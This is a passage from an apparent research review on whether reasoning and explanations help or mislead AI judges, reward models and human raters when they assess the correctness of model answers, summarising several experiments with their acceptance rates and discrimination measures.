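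A model that judges its own answer has usually just written the reasoning, so it can't easily judge the answer without it. Tu and colleagues tested this by asking three Qwen3 models to answer a question and give a verdict in the same response, then comparing these verdicts with those of the same model acting as a separate judge. The table gives the share of answers each accepted, followed by J, calculated from the error shares.

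| Model | Verdict in the same response | Separate judge with reasoning | Separate judge, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% (J = 0.35) | 61.7% (0.35) | 53.7% (0.31) |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.5% (0.28) | 70.9% (0.31) | 60.2% (0.34) |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5% (0.25) | 83.9% (0.21) | 85.1% (0.17) |

The two smaller models accepted about as many answers when they judged their own as when they acted as a separate judge and read the same kind of reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning misleads a judge whether or not the judge wrote it. The largest model's results give little support to this conclusion, since it accepted about as many answers without the reasoning.

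The reasoning also did far less harm here than in the main experiment. When Qwen3-8B was a separate judge, seeing the reasoning raised its J slightly, from 0.31 to 0.35, whereas in the main experiment its J fell from 0.35 to 0.10. The answers being judged were different, with Qwen3-8B right 36.6% of the time in this test and 23.2% in the main one. The prompt may also matter, because a model that knows it will have to give a verdict may discuss its doubts while reasoning, which would make the reasoning more useful to a judge.

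A model is still not an independent judge of its own answers when its earlier text is hidden. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had a model retry questions about medical images that it had answered wrongly, without showing it those answers. The model repeated the same error about 76% of the time.

Self-judging also remains difficult when the judge can reason first. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, including parts of MMLU, and measured how much more often answers the judge accepted were right than answers in general. This gain was smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at answering were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One possible reason is that newer models already check themselves while answering, which leaves fewer errors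 they can catch in a second check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 outputs, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### Irrelevant and false sentences

To find out what in the reasoning sways a judge, Tu and colleagues inserted a short passage of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions, with facts such as the Earth's orbit taking 365 days and adults having 206 bones. In other versions, they made some of the facts false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted.

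| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | True facts at the start | True facts at the end | One false fact at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

True but irrelevant facts were enough to make most judges reject far more answers. Tu and colleagues did not publish separate rates for right and wrong answers in this test, but the totals limit the share of correct answers a judge could have accepted. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers when the facts came first, so even if all of those were correct, it rejected at least 59% of the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected at least 97% of them. The inserted facts have nothing to do with whether an answer is right, so DeepSeek-V3.1's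 rejections cannot have come from spotting wrong answers.

Tu and colleagues describe the true facts as disrupting fluency. Relevance may be a better word, since the sentences read well but are out of place. A judge might also take them as a sign that something has corrupted the response. Facts at the start did more harm than facts at the end. The researchers compare this to how a person who sees an early error distrusts everything after it.

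Making facts false usually lowered acceptance further, but acceptance did not fall steadily as the number of false facts rose. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers with one false fact, 8.6% with two and 23.4% in the version labelled as all false. That label is doubtful, since its printed text keeps the true statement that the Pacific is the largest ocean.

Planted facts of this kind are easy to notice, but errors in real reasoning are often harder to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find flaws planted in reasoning. The models identified contradictions in every attempt and made-up facts in 95.6% of attempts, but missing steps in only 28.4%. So a judge that reliably objects to a stray sentence about the Earth's orbit may still miss the step that makes an answer wrong.

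### A lower bar or poorer discrimination

A judge can accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling them apart, or because it has lowered its bar for all answers. J does not fully separate the two, since it also changes when a judge moves its bar. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, offers a measure that tries to do so:

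d′ = z(h) − z(f).

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the judge's underlying scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the curves and does not depend on the bar.

For Qwen3-8B's answers on Natural Questions, d′ falls from 1.02 to 0.65 when Qwen3-8B is the judge, from 1.73 to 1.51 for GPT-4o and from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude. It also falls for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 1.49 to 1.40, although its J rose. Claude therefore became both stricter and worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If it had kept its original d′ and only become strict enough to accept just 8% of wrong answers, it would have accepted about 67% of the correct ones instead of 56%. With DeepSeek's answers, Claude's d′ falls from 2.6 to 0.4, far more than a change in strictness could explain.

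A newer experiment found that explanations mainly made judges more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions about images such as charts and medical scans. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 96 wrong and 84 correct answers. The judges saw each answer alone, with the reasoning that had produced it, or with a justification written afterwards. The reasoning and justifications were each 80 to 100 words long.

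| What the judge saw | Mean h | Mean f | Mean J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Answer and later justification | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Answer and original reasoning | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

When shown the reasoning, the judges accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, and d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, showed no clear average change. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, even though false acceptance rose by 13 to 14 points. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36–39% of the time.

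Not every judge followed the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its threshold for accepting an answer. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones on the main questions when it saw the justification, with J rising from 0.06 to 0.22, but on a separate set of images it accepted more wrong answers, like the judges that followed the pattern. Both were among the newest models tested, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the pattern, so recent models don't necessarily resist it.

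Cai and colleagues also included two controls to help interpret the inserted facts. Generic text about having examined the image carefully made judges slightly stricter. Reasoning borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter, and they rejected 54% of correct answers instead of 23%. An explanation therefore has to support the particular answer to persuade a judge.

The two experiments' results on discrimination may differ because of the length of the reasoning, the use of images or the choice of models. Discrimination also had little room to fall in the experiment with images, where the judges' mean J was 0.19 from the answer alone.

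### Whether the reasoning should count

Tu and colleagues ask whether reasoning should affect the verdict when the only question is whether the answer is correct. One view is that it should not, because a right answer is still right even if the reasoning is flawed, as with the 76 reached by doubling the even numbers.

The opposing view is that reasoning is evidence about the answer, even if the judge does not have to assess the reasoning itself. An answer is more likely to be correct when the steps are sound and less likely when they contain a visible error. On this view, the judge should use the reasoning only as far as it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Fluent reasoning should not change the verdict if a model produces it equally often for right and wrong answers. Tu and colleagues point out that training usually rewards models for correct final answers without checking the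 reasoning, so a model can give a correct answer with unsound reasoning.

This view seems right in principle, but it requires a judge that can tell good reasoning from bad. Tu and colleagues doubt that a judge unable to assess an answer can assess the argument for it, which has more places to go wrong. But in mathematics, checking is often easier than solving. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to check them by multiplying. The judge therefore needs steps it can check without already knowing the answer, such as "100 − 25 = 75" in the counting example. When a model identifies a person in a music video as Amanda Kessel from memory, its explanation only restates the claim at greater length and gives the judge nothing to check.

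Judges may look mainly at the conclusion even when there are steps to check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gave models 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, and asked them to flag faulty reasoning. For seven of these models, the researchers kept each solution the same but changed the supposedly certified answer that came with it. The models flagged solutions 66 percentage points less often when this answer matched a wrong conclusion, and 58 points more often when it contradicted a correct one.

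### Multiple choice and judges that reason first

No published experiment appears to have repeated Tu and colleagues' comparison on MMLU, MMLU-Pro or GPQA with judges that reason before giving a verdict. *LUMOS* (2026) has a similar design. It asks models to judge proposed answers to multiple-choice questions, and includes the reasoning when the model that answered was prompted to reason. But that prompt can also change the answer, so comparing the two conditions would not isolate the effect of showing the judge the reasoning.

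Results may differ on these benchmarks because the options give the judge specific alternatives to compare, which Natural Questions does not. A judge that reasons first can also work out its own answer before deciding whether to trust the explanation. Cai and colleagues found that reasoning first did not fully protect judges. In variants of their test that included judges reasoning first, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test. The rise was 0.20 to 0.23 when the answer and explanation formed a single open-ended response, as they do in ordinary use.

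Even on a set of easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling the judges to work out an answer before judging raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to no instruction, and telling them to be conservative raised it by 25%, though neither instruction helped every judge.

For MMLU-Pro, there are results for judges that reason first and see the answer's reasoning, but none for the same judges shown the answer alone. Zhou and colleagues found, using 1,196 of its questions, that models that were better at answering were also better at judging on questions of medium difficulty, but almost no better on hard ones, which the models solved only 10–30% of the time.

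In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows how much a judge's performance can vary within the benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two small models with the answer letter removed.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3 12B | J for Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
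| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's responses than Gemma's, and this reversed the comparison between the models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but the judges' verdicts put it 12 to 13 points behind. If the judges' error rates had been the same for both models, a low J would only have shrunk the true gap.

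## Which part of a response a scoring model uses

A scoring model returns a number, so experimenters can delete one part of a response at a time and measure how much the score changes. With a judge that replies with one word, they can see only whether the reasoning changed the verdict. Much of the work with scoring models uses reward models, which developers train to score responses and then use to train other models or pick the best of several answers.

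For a mathematics question x and a solution y, the score r(x, y) estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Developers train the model on solutions labelled z = 1 (correct) or z = 0 (incorrect) by minimising

−[z·log r + (1 − z)·log(1 − r)].

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give the whole response one score, from process reward models, which score each step. An outcome reward model's input includes the reasoning as well as the answer, despite its name.

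### Deleting parts of a solution

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each question in four sets of mathematics problems. They scored each solution with a small process reward model from the Skywork series, using the score of its last step. Then they cut the input in four ways and measured the absolute change in the score.

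| Deleted | What the reward model still reads | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Question | the whole solution | generally smallest |
| First half of the steps | question, later steps, answer | in between |
| Second half of the steps | question, earlier steps | often larger than for the first half |
| All steps | question and final answer box | largest |

The last row is the answer-only format. For the list of numbers from 25 to 100, the reward model would receive the question and a box containing 76.

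Xu and colleagues also paired solutions with the wrong question, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. Each of these changed the score more than deleting the question did. The researchers conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent, and rely little on understanding the problem.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. A written solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so deleting the question removes little information. Changing the question can make a correct solution wrong, so a good scorer should then change its score. *Poolwise* (2026) also found that reward models use the question when they have it. The original response scored higher with its own prompt than with substituted prompts in 94–97% of cases. The result can't apply to a bare letter, because nobody can judge "B" without the question and its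 options.

### Why a changed score may be just as accurate

Suppose a reward model gives a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.6. Cutting one part of each solution lowers both scores by 0.5, to 0.4 and 0.1, but the correct solution still ranks first. Cutting a different part instead changes the scores to 0.7 and 0.8. This second cut does more harm, even though each score moves by only 0.2, because the wrong solution now ranks first.

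Scores can also change because the input looks unfamiliar. Reward models learn from complete solutions and don't normally score anything like a lone answer box. They can be sensitive to form. In *Poolwise*, removing only the hidden marker that ends a response shrank the gap between scores with the right prompt and scores with random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of five models.

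Xu and colleagues therefore also correlated each reward model's ranking after the cut with its ranking before. Deleting the question preserved the order best, while deleting the first half of the steps disturbed it much more. But the correlation still measures agreement with the original scores, which may be wrong.

Their best-of-N test does measure accuracy. A model writes N solutions to a question, the reward model scores them, and the researchers check whether the highest-scoring solution has the right answer. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the individual benchmark scores because two of the published averages do not match them. Qwen2.5-Math 7B wrote 16 solutions per question for the Skywork models to score, and the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B wrote eight for the Llama models.

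| What the reward model reads | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama 8B, outcome | Llama 8B, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Everything | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| No first half | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| No second half | 64.6% | 65.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Wrong question | 65.4% | 64.5% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

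When the Skywork models chose among candidate solutions, deleting the question barely lowered accuracy, while deleting the second half of each solution removed most of the benefit of choosing. These differences are small, though, and individual results are noisy. For example, with eight candidates, the smaller Skywork model did better on MATH500 without the second half (87.0%) than with the question and full solution (84.6%).

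The Llama results, which have more room to vary, don't support the claim that the question matters little. For the outcome model, deleting the question lowered the result by three points, about as much as deleting either half of the solution. Substituting the wrong question removed the benefit entirely. Even a good scorer would provide no benefit in that case, because no candidate solves the substituted question and the scorer would have no basis for choosing between them.

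The best-of-N tables omit the condition that cuts each response down to its answer box, so there is no accuracy result for the deletion that moved the scores most. Such a test would be easy to interpret, because candidates with the same answer would tie and the reward model would only be choosing among different answers. It could choose well even if every score had moved a long way.

### Reasoning with the letter removed

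To test statistical corrections for unreliable judges, Fiedler instead gave prompted judges MMLU-Pro reasoning with the final letter removed. The prompt told each judge that it would see a student's complete reasoning but not the final answer. The judge had to work through the problem itself, then say "Yes" if the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Fiedler compared these verdicts with whether the removed letter was correct.

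Across judges and subjects, J ranged from 0.09 in biology to 0.67 in mathematics. The results for law and engineering show that a judge's strictness can also vary by subject. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B's responses in those two subjects. "Judged accuracy" is the share of its responses that the judge accepted.

| Subject | Judge | h | f | J | True accuracy | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
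| Law | Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 33% | 72% |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 33% | 48% |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 39% | 48% |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 39% | 24% |

Gemma 4 31B had almost the same J in both subjects, but it was lenient in law and strict in engineering, where it rejected more than half of the responses with the right letter. Some of those rejections may have been sound, since a response can reach the right letter by bad reasoning. Fiedler's comparison counts such a rejection as a mistake, even though it followed the prompt's instructions. Likewise, if a model reasons correctly but writes the wrong letter, the comparison counts a judge's approval of the reasoning as a false acceptance.

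The judges may also have been able to tell which letter the model chose, even after it was removed. Fiedler's program looked for phrases such as "the answer is (B)" and removed the letter from the last match. Fiedler notes that this doesn't help if the remaining text makes the answer obvious, for example if the model stated it earlier. Fiedler considers the procedure good enough because the judges' J was moderate instead of nearly perfect. But a moderate J doesn't show that the letter was hidden, because a judge without the key can read the letter and still not know whether it is right. A better check would be to ask a model to guess the missing letter. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-5 could usually name the chosen letter from the reasoning.

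*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of fact-checking, went further and masked every word in a justification that could give away the verdict, including "true", "refuted" and "inaccurately". The equivalent for multiple choice would be to remove every mention of the chosen letter and the wording of its option. The remaining text may still reveal the answer. In the counting example, it would be "100 − 25 is 75. Both ends count, so add one." Anyone can work out the answer from that, and deleting more would mean deleting the reasoning.

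Reasoning can still reveal the answer after the letter is removed, but how much it reveals depends on the model that wrote it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) deleted exact matches of the stated answer from the reasoning, then asked GPT-4o mini for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two replies agreed. They then trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the tasks, in some cases to nearly zero, because the reasoning had become too vague to point to an answer. Removing the letter from such reasoning hides the answer, but it also leaves a judge with little to assess.

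### How unexpected a second model finds the answer

A scorer does not have to be trained to recognise correct answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana have a second model read the question and the first model's response, and measure how unexpected it finds each token. If the second model gives the t-th of T tokens a probability of p_t, given everything before it, the score is

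exp(−(1/T)·Σ log p_t).

A high score suggests an error. On MMLU, the first model answers directly with one token, so the score is 1/p, where p is the probability the second model gives the chosen letter. The score is 1.25 if p is 0.8, and 50 if p is 0.02.

Across 15 pairs of models with at most 8 billion parameters, this score separated wrong MMLU answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The best pair, in which Qwen 7B scored answers by OLMo 7B, a model from another family, reached 0.896, and the worst reached 0.564. A larger gap in accuracy between the two models did not make the score more useful, which Gorbett and Jana take as a sign that differences in training help more. But the scoring model was always at least as accurate as the answering model, so they did not test whether a weaker model could check a stronger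 one.

The score is a graded version of having the second model answer the question and checking whether its letter matches. In the 13 pairs where the second model was more accurate by over five points, the graded score had an average AUROC of 0.749 and letter matching had 0.756, so the probabilities added nothing on average. AUROC equals (1 + J)/2 for a yes-or-no signal, so letter matching had a J of about 0.51. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct gave an AUROC of only 0.518, so these models had useful information about the letter that their direct verdicts didn't reflect.

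The models wrote no reasoning on MMLU, so Gorbett and Jana used GSM8K to test what reasoning adds. They averaged the surprise over either the whole response or only the digits of the final answer. Across eight pairs, the mean AUROC was 0.663 for the whole response and 0.618 for the final answer. They conclude that most of the signal comes from the final answer.

However, the second model read the reasoning in both cases and only the scored tokens changed, so 0.618 is not an answer-only result. It may largely measure whether the final number follows from the steps before it. After "100 − 25 = 75, so the list has", 75 is hardly surprising, even though it is wrong. The surprise should come earlier, at the failure to count both ends, but averaging over a long response can dilute it.

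The results also varied widely between pairs. Scoring the full reasoning was better in six of the eight, by as much as 0.17, while scoring the final answer was better in the other two, by about 0.1. With so few pairs, several of which share a model, the average advantage of 0.045 could be due to chance.

A real answer-only method did much better on GSM8K. When the second model solved the problem itself and compared final answers, the mean AUROC over 15 pairs was 0.898. This shows that a judge able to solve the problem can learn a lot from a final answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. The second model was more accurate than the first in every pair, so the result does not show that every judge could do the same.

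### Where the useful signal lies

None of these designs compares the accuracy of one scorer on the same responses with and without everything but the answer.

| Design | Task | What it can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting solutions (Xu and colleagues) | mathematics | which deletions move scores or spoil the choice of a solution | accuracy with only the answer box |
| Removing the letter (Fiedler) | MMLU-Pro | how well the remaining reasoning predicts a correct letter | the same judges with the letter restored |
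| Scoring tokens (Gorbett and Jana) | mathematics, and MMLU without reasoning | how informative the surprise is at different places | a second model that reads only the answer on GSM8K |

A complete test would give one scorer four versions of each response: reasoning and letter, letter only, reasoning only, and neither. The empty version matters because a scorer could beat chance using the question alone, by identifying easy questions, which models answer correctly more often.

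Two of the three comparisons of response parts rely on mathematics or draw their most relevant result from it, which limits how far their findings apply to MMLU. On questions that test recall, the reasoning may contain no steps to check, so the letter may hold nearly everything the scorer can use.

Even in mathematics, reward models that score each step can rely on the final answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examined where these models give their lowest score, because that score largely decides whether a solution gets picked. In four open models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. The paper attributes this to developers' habit of tuning reward models on best-of-N tests, which reward correct answers regardless of the reasoning behind them. Another, less worrying explanation is that some of these models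 learn to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from each step, and that chance is lowest once a wrong answer has been written.

The same models were poor at finding flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. On 259 very hard problems with such solutions, one Skywork model found the flaw only 13% of the time. A 72-billion-parameter model found it 65% of the time. Its developers had discarded training examples on which two ways of labelling the steps disagreed.

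## People judging answers with and without explanations

Several experiments have tested how well people judge a model's answers when they see more or less of its response.

### Longer explanations of MMLU answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on MMLU. It used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. For each model, the researchers chose 350 questions on which its confidence ranged from low to high. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and an explanation it wrote after choosing the letter. Participants estimated the probability that the answer was right, then answered the question themselves.

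Eighty people first saw the models' default explanations. Their estimates of whether the answers were correct barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and 0.60 for PaLM 2. The probability each model assigned to the letter it chose did much better, at about 0.75 for both models. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

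In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models word their answers as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and include a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". A third group judged trivia answers from a GPT-4o model in the same way.

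People gave higher estimates when they saw short explanations than when they saw none, and higher still when the explanations were long. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three groups, the mean AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

The shortest condition is close to the answer-only format, but it adds a statement of confidence. The researchers used all three statements with each question, whatever the model's actual confidence, so the statement was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People still gave much lower estimates after "not sure". This probably pulled the AUROC towards 0.5, perhaps most when people had nothing else to read. With a bare letter, the AUROC might therefore have been somewhat higher than 0.57.

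A larger experiment found that showing reasoning increased trust, but found no further effect from making the reasoning longer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people predict hiring decisions from candidates' ratings, with advice from an AI system. In the second half, people also saw an important rating that they knew the AI lacked. They then agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time with no reasoning shown, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The extra rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. In both experiments, trust increased most clearly when people were given any reasons at all.

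### Problems that people cannot solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included a condition in which participants saw answers without any explanation. The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight problems from JEE-Bench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Some are multiple-choice and others ask for a number. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 supplied the answers, and half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

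The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the raw text it produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was correct, and the other saw reasons for and against it.

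The paper reports the hit rate h and the precision p, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate is

f = h(1 − p)/p.

For the answer-only group, h is 0.609 and p is 0.533, so f is about 0.53.

| What people saw | h | f | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 60.4% |
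| Answer and summary of the trace | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 56.2% |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this for traces. If traces only persuaded people, they would accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, as the weak AI judges did on short factual questions. With traces, people's hit rate rose by 15 points but their false acceptance rate rose by only about 2, and J rose as much as it did with arguments for and against. Another table in the paper, with slightly different counts, shows a false acceptance rate of 54% both with and without the trace.

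The paper also reports "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47%, compared with 42% for those who saw the trace and 44% for those who saw the one-sided explanation.

People's ratings of the traces also support the paper's conclusion. On the same page as the verdict, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published figures imply that people who found a trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. Those who found it unhelpful accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. People who found a trace helpful were therefore poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, people who had already decided to accept an answer may have been more likely to call its trace helpful.

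People rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the trace 57% of the time, although they judged slightly more accurately with the trace. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found a similar mismatch. Its 50 participants preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a series of smaller problems, but found planted errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. All the original traces led to correct answers, so the experiment tested how well people checked reasoning, not whether they could spot a wrong answer.

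The differences between the five conditions are also uncertain. With about 200 judgements per condition, the 6.6-point gap between the answer-only and trace groups is about 1.3 standard errors. A gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. This calculation overstates the precision, because eight judgements by one person usually provide less information than eight by different people.

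Palod and colleagues also report a regression that allows for differences between people and problems, in which the answer-only group did significantly worse than the group that saw arguments for and against (p = 0.032). But the regression's confidence interval is narrower than 200 fully independent judgements per condition would normally give. The paper's simpler comparison seems safer to rely on, and there the difference is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The study therefore doesn't establish whether any of the explanations improved people's judgement.

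### Arguments for and against an answer

The false acceptance rate was lowest, at 47%, when people saw arguments for and against the answer. It was 53% with the answer alone and 58% with the one-sided explanation. People also had a higher hit rate when they saw both sides than when they saw the answer alone, so they were not simply rejecting more answers. The difference from the one-sided explanation is about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

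This format might help because a critic can point to a real mistake only when the answer is wrong. For example, if a model counts 75 numbers in the list from 25 to 100, a critic can object that it left out one end. If the model correctly counts 76, the critic can only warn that people often miscount.

One of the study's examples shows the second case. For a correct answer to a calculus problem, the argument against it listed mistakes a solver might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not identify any in the answer. A reader who knows calculus could dismiss this argument, but other readers might doubt the answer because of it. The format also depends on the model that writes the objections, because if the model can't find the mistake in a wrong answer, its objections to right and wrong answers may be equally vague.

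In an earlier experiment, however, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no clear benefit from showing some participants arguments for each of two possible answers. Participants could also get more information by questioning the language model about its answer, so this result does not rule out a benefit for people who see only a fixed response.

### A larger study of short factual answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the two formats on 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. In the table, accepting Theta's answer means giving the same answer.

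| What people saw | h | f | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.67 | 0.78 | −0.11 |
| Answer and explanation | 0.78 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| Answer and sources | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

J is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. The wrong answers therefore tended to look more plausible than the right ones.

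Without sources, the explanation raised the hit rate by 11 points and the false acceptance rate by 5. With sources, it raised them by about 7 and 9. The average increases were about 9 and 7 points, so the explanation made people more accepting but hardly changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. "Persuasive but not informative" fits this result better than the result for the reasoning traces. This may be because the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones, while R1 produced its traces as it tried to solve the problems, so they could contain real signs of difficulty.

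Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in ways people could spot without specialist knowledge. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation.

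J was highest when people saw sources without an explanation, although people opened a link only about 28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made the evidence easier to reach by letting 208 people open the documents behind an AI fact-checker's verdict on the same screen. People named the evidence as the most useful information whether or not they saw an explanation, but they used it less often when they had one. The study does not show how people judge a bare verdict, because even the group without explanations could open the documents and see how certain the AI was.

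### People who can check the answer themselves

Palod and colleagues chose people who would struggle to solve the problems but knew enough to follow an explanation. Someone who can solve a problem can judge the answer without reading the explanation, so including such people would hide differences between formats. The choice also reflects a common situation, in which people ask a model because they don't know the answer. But it means that the main results provide little evidence about experts.

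Participants in the study said before each verdict whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80% of answers correctly in the answer-only condition and 64% with the trace. When they said they could not solve the problem, the figures were 47% and 59%. This is some indirect evidence that the trace might help people who cannot check an answer and distract those who can. But the published averages imply that the 80% is based on only about 40 judgements, and the comparison is between different people who rated their own knowledge.

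Feeling knowledgeable about a subject may not be enough to judge answers well, either. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who expected to answer more than half of the questions in a subject correctly had an AUROC of 0.600 when judging GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

For *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 university students who had passed a test of judging worked mathematics answers and finding the errors in them. The main study used 40 answers to moderately difficult competition problems from MATH500, and half of the answers were correct. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight with it, with no scratch paper and at most four minutes per answer.

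The students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. The difference is less than one standard error, so the study found no clear effect. The entry test had selected students who were good at reading justifications, which should have favoured the full-response format. With so few students, the study could still have missed a modest benefit from the justifications.

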